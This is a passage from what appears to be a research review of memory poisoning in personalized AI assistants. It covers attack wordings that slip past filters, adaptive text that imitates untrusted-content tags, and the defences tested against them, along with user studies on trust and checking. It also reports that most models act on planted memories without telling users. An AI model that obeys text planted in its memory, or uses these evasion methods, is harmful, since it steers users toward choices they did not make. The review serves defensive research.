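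Detection depended heavily on how the emails were worded. One version of each email contained an order, such as to copy an outside address on all client correspondence. Another politely and falsely introduced the same address as belonging to a new colleague who handles records. PromptArmor, a defence that asks a language model to look for prompt injection, caught 85 percent of the orders but only 6 percent of the polite versions. DataFilter, a model trained for the purpose, caught no emails of either kind.

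### Rules and markers at writing

The cheapest defence at the writing step is a rule in the system prompt that tells the assistant not to form memories from outside text. Pulipaka and colleagues tested four versions on assistants that save memories with a tool:

- a plain rule
- an optimized rule, which a program called GEPA rewrites repeatedly to block attacks that got past earlier drafts
- markers, which wrap outside text in tags that label it untrusted and add a reminder not to save anything from it
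- the plain rule combined with markers

They ran the original attack and an adaptive one, which they redesigned with the defence in place. The table gives the injection rate in percent for 500 attempts to plant a false preference, belief or personal detail, with the original attack before the arrow and the adaptive one after it:

| Defence | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi-K2.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
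|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 99.8 | 64.2 | 88.6 | 95.0 | 96.2 |
| Plain rule | 96.8 → 93.2 | 94.6 → 90.4 | 21.0 → 6.6 | 0 → 0 | 86.6 → 98.8 | 89.4 → 96.6 |
| Optimized rule | 0 → 2.6 | 1.2 → 15.2 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 6.2 → 64.6 | 0.4 → 25.2 |
| Markers | 69.6 → 84.0 | 4.6 → 4.8 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 4.8 → 3.2 | 78.8 → 67.4 |
| Plain rule and markers | 16.0 → 26.4 | 1.8 → 2.6 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0.2 | 3.4 → 3.0 | 68.2 → 56.4 |

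(For the optimized rule on DeepSeek, the paper's text gives 21.8 percent under adaptive attack instead of the 25.2 in its table.)

The same plain rule stopped every attempt on Gemini and almost none on GPT-5.4. The optimized rule seemed to work well before the adaptive attack, which raised the attack success rate on Kimi from 6.2 to 64.6 percent. No single defence worked on all six models, but operators can choose one to suit the model they run. With the best defence for each model, whichever attack did better succeeded in at most 3.4 percent of attempts on five models and about 25 percent on DeepSeek.

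A determined attacker might do better than these figures suggest. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the adaptive text on a stand-in model, GLM-4.7-Flash, then used it against all six models. It worked less often than the original text on Claude with the plain rule, but someone targeting Claude could tune the text on Claude itself. The text tuned against the markers imitated the tags, which made it unclear where the untrusted text ended.

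The plain and optimized rules did not stop the assistants from saving memories when users asked directly. But in the study by Dash and colleagues, ChatGPT saved most memories without being asked. This check doesn't show whether the rules also block useful unprompted memories, such as a new budget in a file from Marta's accountant.

### Scoring each memory before saving it

Torres and colleagues built a defence called AM-Sentry that checks each candidate memory before storage. It has three levels of strictness. At the most lenient level, a language model simply decides whether the information will be useful later. At the middle level, the model scores four properties from 0 to 1, and two formulas combine them:

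usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

AM-Sentry saves a memory if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. The type score is 1.0 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.5 for a preference and 0.1 for contact details. The origin score is 1.0 for the user and 0.2 for an untrusted email.

An instruction in an untrusted email has a vulnerability of 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8, so AM-Sentry rejects it. A claim that Marta prefers a certain supplier scores only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the accountant's false address scores 0.08, so both pass this test. The usefulness test could still reject either claim, but a memory with no trust passes if the model rates it essential. This probably explains much of the weakness of the middle level, which still admitted at least 70 percent of the polite attacks on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

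The strictest level uses a seven-item checklist that includes the memory's source, contradictions with other memories, and whether anyone could verify the claim. AM-Sentry rejects a memory outright if the model flags it as able to redirect messages, leak information or otherwise cause harm. A second model then checks for signs that the text manipulated the first one. On average, this level admitted 15 percent of the polite attacks with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 77 percent with the small model Llama 3.1 8B.

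### Screening at retrieval

AM-Sentry can also check memories again when the assistant retrieves them. A language model drops any that are irrelevant to the request, contradict trusted information, give orders without a trusted source, or make unverifiable claims from an untrusted source. Combined with the strictest saving policy, this check reduced the success rate of the whole attack to below 12 percent on average for the three stronger models and to 20 percent for Llama. Torres and colleagues conclude that the combination "almost completely blocks" GhostWriter on most models, which overstates the result because the attack could still work about once in nine tries.

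The defences reduced measured usefulness only slightly. On the memory system A-Mem, the word-overlap score F1 fell by 0.01 to 0.04 with the screen or the strictest policy. The exceptions were DeepSeek, whose score hardly changed, and Llama, whose score fell with each stricter policy. ExpeL also did worse under stricter policies. In most cases, the agents' tool calls stayed about as accurate as before.

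However, the simulated week may understate this drawback. All five sample events that Torres and colleagues print come from coworkers, whom AM-Sentry trusts more than outsiders. A source check would do the most harm when genuine news comes from clients or suppliers, as in Karunanidhi's test where the correct answers came from an untrusted channel. Torres and colleagues also chose the weights in their formulas by intuition and did not test an attacker who knew about the defence. Such an attacker could, for example, word a claim as contact details instead of a workflow.

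### A guarantee from random samples

The defences so far depend on a model correctly judging a text, and an attacker can keep rewording the text until the model gets it wrong. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, argues that no content-only filter can guarantee safety against such rewording. The proof assumes that the attacker can always find fluent text close to the user's question. This assumption fits filters that test for relevance better than it fits "any" filter, since a filter that rejected everything would block every attack.

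In the signing part of SMSR (Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval), a server attaches a code to each memory, using a secret key to compute it from the memory's text, session and time. The assistant ignores memories without a valid code. An intruder who writes straight into the database can't produce one, and the success rate of such attacks fell from 93–100 percent to zero. But the code proves only that a memory came through the normal saving process. Summary buttons, hostile emails and Rehberger's document all make the assistant save the memory, so the server would sign those memories too.

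For these cases, SMSR relies on repeated sampling:

1. The software retrieves the 20 memories closest to the question.
2. It draws five of them at random, and the model answers from those alone.
3. It repeats the draw until it has five answers.
4. A judge, also a language model, labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the software returns an answer with the most common label.

If one of the 20 memories is planted, a draw of five misses it with probability 15/20, or 75 percent. In general, with m memories, t of them planted, and k in each draw, the probability is:

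p = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Sharma assumes the worst, that every answer that draws on the planted memory is malicious. The attacker then needs at least three of the five answers, which happens with probability:

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ = 0.104

This is the certificate: with one planted memory among the 20, the attack succeeds at most 10.4 percent of the time, however cleverly the attacker words it. The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of planted memories grows:

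| Planted memories | Highest success rate among 20 | Memories to retrieve for a limit of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 21 |
| 2 | 40.2% | 39 |
| 3 | 68.4% | 57 |

In 450 trials on questions about an invented company's policies, one planted memory among 20 succeeded 8.0 percent of the time (interval 5.8 to 10.9), which is consistent with the limit. With only 11 memories to draw from, the success rate was 37.8 percent and the limit 41.5 percent, so a new user with few memories would get little protection. In a more realistic test, the attacker only chatted with the agent, and the agent itself wrote the false policy into memory. SMSR reduced the success rate from 65.3 to 5.3 percent over 150 trials.

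SMSR needs ten model calls per question instead of one. The share of harmless questions answered correctly fell from 90 to 85 percent. Sharma ran 80 trials with harmless questions, so if they were split evenly among the four configurations, the drop is one question out of 20.

The defence could do much more harm to a personal assistant's answers, because random draws leave out true memories as readily as false ones. If just one of the 20 memories records that Marta dislikes long contracts, that memory is drawn for a majority of the five answers only 10.4 percent of the time. The 85 percent is hard to reconcile with this unless several memories supported each answer or the model could often answer without them.

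### What the certificate leaves uncovered

In the proof of the guarantee, a malicious answer needs three of the five votes to win, but the procedure returns the most common of three labels. If two answers are malicious, two are "neither" and one is correct, the vote is tied. The 10.4 percent limit therefore holds only if ties never go to the malicious answer, which a developer could easily ensure.

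The judge is a harder problem, because every test question had one correct answer and one false answer chosen in advance. Marta's question about card readers has neither, so a judge would struggle to tell an honest recommendation from one based on a planted preference. If it could do so reliably, the assistant could discard the bad answer without a vote.

The limit also applies to each question separately. If Marta asks ten questions and each carries the full 10.4 percent risk, the chance of at least one malicious answer is about two in three (1 − 0.896¹⁰ = 0.67). It also doesn't restrict how many memories an attacker can plant. Sharma suggests quotas on how much each user can write and a filter for near-duplicates, but Marta's inbox has no quota on messages from suppliers.

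### At use

A defence can also compare the model's answers with and without its memories, and use the one without memories if they conflict. Sharma tested a version of this check, modelled on an earlier defence called A-MemGuard, under the same conditions as SMSR. The attack succeeded 3.8 percent of the time against this check and 8.0 percent against SMSR, so the check did at least as well in practice despite having no guarantee.

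The check would suit personalization poorly, though. The assistant remembers that Marta wants low fees in order to change its answer, so the check could discard her real preference along with the supplier's false one.

Even without an added defence, models sometimes ignore a planted memory, but most rarely tell the user. Pulipaka and colleagues ran 200 tasks on each of six models acting as agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on the planted memory in 66 tasks, ignored it in 85 and explicitly refused to follow it in 49. The other five models acted on it in 91 to 106 tasks, ignored it in 91 to 98 and refused in only 1 to 12. Ignoring a planted memory protects the current task, but the memory remains stored and may fit the next request better.

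### What vendors describe

Microsoft lists four safeguards for Microsoft 365 Copilot and its Azure AI services. It filters known patterns of prompt injection, separates the user's instructions from outside content, lets users see and control their memories, and monitors for new attacks. Several of these resemble defences that researchers have tested, but Microsoft's post gives no figures for how many attacks they stop or how often they block something harmless.

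Pulipaka and colleagues came closer to measuring the safeguards in real products. Besides their main tests on reconstructed systems, they tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three public websites. The assistant saved the false memory in 24 cases on ChatGPT with GPT-5.4, 24 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22 on Kimi-K2.6. They chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a new attack would succeed. Still, the live products' protections at the time stopped very few of these attacks. Copilot was not among the three, and OpenAI has since redesigned ChatGPT's memory.

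### Viewing, deleting and switching off memory

Copilot users can view and delete individual memory entries or switch memory off. Microsoft advises them to delete any entry they don't remember creating. This is a poor test for planted memories, because users don't deliberately create most of the genuine ones either. The list can also be long. In the study by Dash and colleagues, users who had any entries had 32 on average. Microsoft warns that people who suspect poisoning "wouldn't know how to check or fix it".

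Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references, but reports no test of this advice. The explanation might expose the planted memory, but the assistant could equally justify recommending the supplier's card reader by citing its fees, without mentioning the memory.

Deleting an entry helps only if its source is gone too. If the supplier's email is still in Marta's inbox, the assistant can retrieve it directly or save the claim again. Clearing the whole memory at regular intervals removes the false entry without Marta having to recognize it. If she did this every 30 days, a memory planted at a random time would last 15 days on average, but she would also lose her genuine preferences each time. Switching memory off is a stronger measure, but it leaves pasted custom instructions in place and doesn't fix a model trained on dishonest ratings.

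Source labels would make a memory list easier to check. "Prefers this brand of card reader" looks harmless by itself but suspicious next to the address of the supplier's website. But the label has to identify where the text originally came from. A label that records only the channel would name Marta as the source of a paragraph she had pasted, and the source filter made the same mistake in the CAPTURE tests.

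Asking for confirmation before saving would give Marta a chance to stop a false entry before it affects any answer. In Rehberger's attack, Gemini showed a notice only after it had stored the facts. The request would need to show the exact sentence to be saved and have her answer with a separate button, because a "yes" typed into the chat triggered that attack. If the assistant asked about every entry, she would probably start clicking through without reading. It could ask only about entries that draw on outside text or favour a company, but it would have to recognize those entries correctly.

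How well these controls work depends on whether people notice a planted entry, and the experiments on technical defences don't show whether they do. Pulipaka and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically evaluate deletion, correction, user review or editing based on a memory's source. Torres and colleagues used simulated office data and no real users, as did Sharma. Researchers could test this directly by adding one false sentence to each participant's own memory list, asking participants to review their lists, and counting how many delete the false sentence and how many true entries they delete by mistake.

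## Studies of user trust and checking

A planted preference harms Marta only if she acts on the answer it biases, and she may check it first. Whether she checks depends more on her than on the software, so the evidence has to come from experiments and surveys with people.

Trust is an attitude towards an assistant, while reliance is what a person does with its answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) takes this distinction from research on automation. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, add skepticism, which is recognizing that an answer may need checking. Someone can doubt an answer and follow it anyway, or check it and miss the error. Verification effort is the work a user does to check an answer before relying on it, and over-reliance is accepting a wrong answer.

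Nearly all the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed measured reliance, and far fewer measured skepticism or checking. Many claims about how carefully people check are therefore guesses based on their final decisions.

### Five days with an assistant that remembers

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, is the most direct test of whether memory makes people more trusting. In the study, 992 people talked to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The first group's model had no information about them. The second group's model received summaries of their earlier sessions, and the third group's received a summary of a long questionnaire they had filled in beforehand. The second and third groups rated their models as more personal than the first group did, by 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations (Cohen's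 d).

After the last session, participants saw AI suggestions for unusual uses of a household item, some of them impossible. They believed that part of their bonus depended on submitting plausible ones. On average, people whose model had memory accepted 0.12 more impossible suggestions than the control group (d = 0.05), and people in the questionnaire group accepted 0.17 more (d = 0.07). Neither difference was statistically significant. Based on the standard error, the memory effect is between about 0.3 fewer and 0.5 more suggestions, so memory is unlikely to have a large effect on whether people accept obviously bad advice.

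But planted advice can be plausible, as the supplier's card reader is for a bakery, so a second result is more relevant. The memory group accepted 0.48 more plausible suggestions than the control group (d = 0.17, p = 0.027). This analysis was exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests. The task also rewarded people for picking plausible suggestions, so accepting more of them was not a mistake. The result hints that memory makes people more willing to accept any reasonable suggestion, but a study designed to test this would have to replicate it.

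Participants also reported how willing they were to take the model's advice. After the first day, both personalized groups were less willing than the control group, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. Memory can't explain this, since there was nothing to remember on the first day. Akbulut and colleagues suspect the cause was the extra instructions that told both personalized models how to use personal information. Willingness then rose in every group. By their estimates, the memory group's gap with the control group shrank only from 0.34 to about 0.26 points by the fifth day, while the questionnaire group's shrank from 0.39 to about 0.19.

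Repeated use had a clearer effect than personalization. As the days passed, participants in all three groups found the model more competent and more useful, and felt closer to it. If this continues over months, Marta may come to trust her assistant simply because she uses it every day. But the study lasted only five days, the researchers chose the topics, and they report no measure of whether anyone checked the advice.

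### When personalization lowers trust

Other studies disagree about whether personalization raises or lowers trust. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) cites earlier work in which personalized health advice from an AI increased trust, and trust made people more willing to adopt the advice. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), which studied agents that act on a user's behalf, people trusted a fully personalized agent less than one with no personalization (a difference of 0.97 in the statistical model) or one that respected their privacy preferences (0.88).

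Privacy probably explains much of this. The fully personalized agent also caused the most concern about personal data, whereas people who ask for health advice expect to discuss their health. Control over memory seems to matter too. In *What should AI forget?* (2026), median trust rose from 3 to 4 among 15 users when they could isolate parts of an assistant's memory. The increase is welcome if the controls work, but a settings page could also reassure a user whose memory list already contains a planted entry.

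### Does knowing the listener make an AI more persuasive?

Studies seem at first to conflict on how much personalization makes AI more persuasive. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated political and social questions with either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive in 64 percent of the untied comparisons with a human debater. The odds of people ending up closer to its position were 81 percent higher than with a human opponent (interval 26 to 161 percent). *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments, with about 77,000 people. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better prompting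 up to 27 percent. Personalization had a small effect by comparison, as Akbulut and colleagues also note.

The 64 percent figure comes from comparing a personalized AI with human debaters, so it combines GPT-4's advantage over humans with the advantage of knowing the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues isolated the effect of personalization better by comparing AI models with one another. They also tested several personalization methods, including prompts, additional training and personalized reward models. Their result is therefore the better guide to what personal data adds to a political argument.

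This may not hold for shopping. Akbulut and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT matched messages to readers' psychological profiles. The matched messages influenced readers significantly more than unmatched ones did, including in how much they were willing to pay.

Even if personalization has only a small effect on persuasion, that would do little to protect Marta. In these experiments, the AI has a fixed position and adapts its arguments to the listener, whereas a poisoned memory changes which product the assistant recommends. The supplier gains even if Marta finds the recommendation no more convincing than usual, as long as she follows her assistant's advice as often as usual.

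### Logged visits to other websites

How often a user follows an assistant's advice without checking it may depend on how much they trust the assistant. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant diversity after Brazil. A chatbot's answer appeared next to each question, and three of the six answers were wrong for every participant. Half of the chatbots were neutral, while the others used emojis and phrases like "Amazing question!" Participants could question the chatbot, press a button for a web search or visit any other website, and a browser extension recorded the addresses they visited.

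Most people either always checked or never did. Of the 199 people, 82 visited a website other than an AI tool for all six questions and 63 for none. Whether the chatbot was right had no measurable effect on whether they visited such sites. People who judged a question hard for the chatbot were more likely to visit them, but the strongest measured predictor was general trust in chatbots.

With each additional standard deviation of trust, the odds of visiting a non-AI website fell to about a fifteenth (a drop of 2.72 in log-odds). The drop is so large partly because the model allows for very large differences between individuals. Given the estimated size of those differences, it corresponds to a correlation of roughly −0.45 between trust and a person's tendency to check, which is still substantial.

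Trusting participants asked the experiment's chatbot more follow-up questions and visited fewer other sources, so some of them used the chatbot itself to check its answer.

Participants filled in the trust scale after the six questions, although Yazan and colleagues describe trust as something people already had before the study. Someone who had just found two errors by the chatbot would probably report less trust, in which case low trust was partly a result of checking and not only a cause of it. Most people also abandoned the survey when they learned they had to install the extension. Those who stayed may be unusually relaxed about software or unusually willing to follow instructions.

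The warm style didn't change how often people checked, but it roughly doubled the odds that they agreed with a wrong answer (p = 0.030). This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the effect on agreement was no longer significant when right and wrong answers were combined, and warmth did not significantly lower accuracy. Every participant with the warm chatbot also got the same style, so the warmth wasn't personalized. The closest link to personalization is that many assistants store preferences about tone. An attacker could conceivably plant one, but this experiment doesn't test that.

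### A survey that found no link

Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, asked 153 people, nearly all frequent chatbot users, to rate two statements from 1 to 5: that they generally trust the chatbot's answers, and that they double-check information before acting on it. The correlation between the ratings was 0.01, with a 95 percent interval from −0.15 to 0.17. About 67 percent agreed that they double-check, and 37 percent agreed that they trust the answers.

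| | Yazan and colleagues | Pyae |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 199 adults, average age 46 | 153, mostly students in technical subjects |
| Measure of trust | Four questions, asked after the task | One question |
| Measure of checking | Recorded website visits | One question about habits |
| Task | Six factual questions, half of the chatbot's answers wrong | Everyday use, as people remembered it |
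| Link between trust and checking | Strongly negative | None detected |

Self-reports of checking may be unreliable. In *Semantic Commit* (2025), a study of people editing an AI's memory, eight participants said they did not trust the AI to make changes without checking them by hand. Yet five participants skipped parts of the document that the new tool had not flagged. If trusting users claim to check more than they do, a survey will understate the link between trust and reduced checking.

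Answers to single questions are also noisy. If half of the variation in each answer is noise, a true correlation of −0.45 would show up as about −0.22. That is outside Pyae's main interval, so noise alone doesn't reconcile the two studies. But when Pyae removed five careless respondents, who had given the same answer to all ten rating questions, the correlation moved to −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04, which includes −0.22. Because removing five people shifts the result so much, the study can't rule out a moderate link, so Pyae claims "no detectable association" instead of independence.

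The two studies may also have measured different kinds of checking. A student who asks the chatbot "is that right?" can report that she double-checked. In the experiment, trust increased this kind of checking but reduced visits to other sources. A survey question that covers both could show no effect because the two changes cancel out. Neither study tested this explanation, but it fits both results.

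Pyae recruited from online communities interested in technology, and 91 percent of the sample used chatbots at least weekly. Double-checking may be routine for engineering students whatever they think of the tool. But in another technically minded group, 22 of 63 students, researchers and professionals said they would trust an AI literature review system's summaries without further checking after briefly trying it (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026, *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*).

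The recorded visits are the better evidence on poisoning because they show whether people consulted a source the attacker doesn't control. Trusting people did so less often, but the visits can't establish that trust was the cause.

### A good record followed by a wrong answer

To establish the cause, a study would have to change how much people trust an assistant. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, came close by controlling the assistant's track record. In their first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an AI advisor, GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired. A system prompt told the advisor which answer to defend and allowed it to lie, so the set-up resembles a poisoned prompt template more than a poisoned memory.

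Over the first four conversations, the advisor was always right, right half the time or always wrong, and students learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, it disagreed with the student on a question the student felt unsure about. Students adopted its answer 95 percent of the time if it had always been right, 80 percent if it had been right half the time and 61 percent if it had always been wrong. Students who guessed would have chosen its answer about 40 percent of the time.

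The cases most relevant to poisoning are those in which an advisor with a perfect record then defended a false answer. Of the 24 students who faced this, 96 percent adopted the false answer. A poisoned assistant would have a similar record, because it answers Marta's questions about flour and payroll correctly and is wrong only about card readers.

Students could learn to distrust a bad advisor only because they found out who was right. In experiments without this feedback, people followed a consistently wrong advisor 48 percent of the time and a consistently right one 38 percent of the time. Jones and colleagues treat the two advisors as equally persuasive. Marta gets little feedback on her choice of card reader, because she will buy only one and won't find out what the others would have cost her.

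After the experiment with feedback, students could tell roughly how often the advisor had been wrong, but not why. For the advisor that was always wrong, they rated honest error and deliberate deception almost equally, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. If Marta notices a bad recommendation from her assistant, she may likewise assume it was an ordinary mistake and never open her memory list.

These rates are probably higher than in everyday life. The students had no stake in the answers, had agreed to some deception and weren't allowed to consult outside sources. The experiment therefore shows how a good record affects acceptance, but not whether it also makes people check less.

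### What people notice

Users sometimes recognize that an assistant is steering them. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people eleven pairs of responses, each with one manipulative and one neutral response. Participants readily noticed apparent commercial motives, invasions of privacy and an overconfident tone, but often missed flattery, politeness and excessive length, which look like normal chatbot behavior. A memory that makes the assistant praise one supplier effusively might therefore make users suspicious. However, participants could compare the manipulative response with a neutral one, while Marta sees only one answer.

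Software could help by pointing out suspicious passages. The interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) labels manipulative tactics in an assistant's messages and summarizes them for the whole conversation. Such labels depend on the assistant's wording, so they may miss a planted preference, which can change the recommendation without changing the tone.

Asking the assistant to justify itself, as Microsoft advises, could make users less likely to notice its errors. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people judge details that an AI had extracted from three articles about conservation. About 30 percent of the details were wrong. One group checked them against the full article, another against the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third against an explanation written by a language model. Checking against the paragraphs took less time than checking against the full article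 and was about as accurate. The explanations also saved time, but people who used them were less likely to detect errors.

The instructions required the model to justify each answer, although it sometimes explained that the answer was wrong. A chatbot is in a similar position when it defends its own recommendation. Source text did better in this test because readers could check the claim against the article.

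### Why checking can miss a planted preference

Every wrong answer in these checking experiments contradicted a fact that someone could look up. The next two arguments concern a different case and are inferences, because no study here tested them on a poisoned assistant.

A recommendation can be biased even if every statement in it is true. Suppose the assistant tells Marta that the supplier's reader charges 1.4 percent per sale, accepts contactless cards and arrives in two days. She looks up all three claims and finds that they are correct, but the assistant left out the three-year contract and a rival that charges 1.1 percent. To discover the bias, she would have to research products the assistant never mentioned, which takes far more effort than confirming three facts. Confirming those facts may even make her more confident in a bad choice.

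When a user asks the same assistant again, it draws on the same memory. If a planted preference biased 80 percent of relevant answers and the answers were independent, two answers would both be biased 64 percent of the time. Real answers are unlikely to be independent, because two versions of a question about card readers have similar embeddings and retrieval will usually return the same memory for both. The true figure could be close to 80 percent. The second answer then looks like confirmation, and in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, agreement between sources was the reason people gave most often for accepting an answer. A web search by the assistant isn't fully independent either, since ChatGPT's memory can shape its search queries.

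Marta would do better to ask the question with memory switched off, or to ask a different assistant, and compare the answers. This comparison is hard to automate because software has difficulty distinguishing her real preferences from planted ones, but she can recognize when her own dislike of long contracts explains the difference. The comparison fails if she has imported her old memories into the second assistant, or if the bias comes from training on ratings instead of memory.

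The same experiment offers slight, indirect support for using a second AI. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, while visits to ordinary websites made no difference. However, people were no more accurate on the questions where they used other AI tools more than usual, so the higher accuracy may be due to the kind of person who consults several tools rather than to the tools. Ordinary searching was also at a disadvantage because the questions were ones on which websites contradict each other.

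### The missing experiment

No study seems to have poisoned a personalization layer and then measured users' trust or verification effort, at least among the computer science preprints where most of this research appears. Several come close. *When AI Persuades* (2026) had 205 people rate their trust in AI answers accompanied by adversarial explanations, but it changed the explanations, not what the system stored. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) had people set up a laptop on a chatbot's advice and compared what they said about trust with what they did, but the chatbot started afresh after every task, so nothing could carry over.

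A suitable experiment could combine these methods. Participants would use an assistant for a few weeks, long enough for it to store real memories. The researchers would then measure trust before any manipulation, which avoids the timing problem in *The Decision to Verify*. Next, they would add one false preference to the stored memories of a randomly chosen half of the participants. They could insert it directly because other studies already measure how often such entries get stored.

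Some time later, all participants would choose a product with the assistant's help. To tell a biased choice from a matter of taste, the researchers would need to know which product suits each person best, for example by asking detailed questions about fees, contracts and speed at the start. A browser extension would record which sources people consulted, and the assistant's records would show whether they asked it again or opened their memory list. A third group using the same assistant without memory would show whether personalization changes how much people check.

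Such a study would have to be fairly large. If 20 percent of people would pick the supplier's product anyway and the planted memory raised this to 30 percent, the study would need about 290 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. For a rise to only 25 percent, it would need about 1,100 per group. The researchers would also have to tell participants afterwards what they had planted, delete it, and make sure nobody was left with a contract they didn't want.
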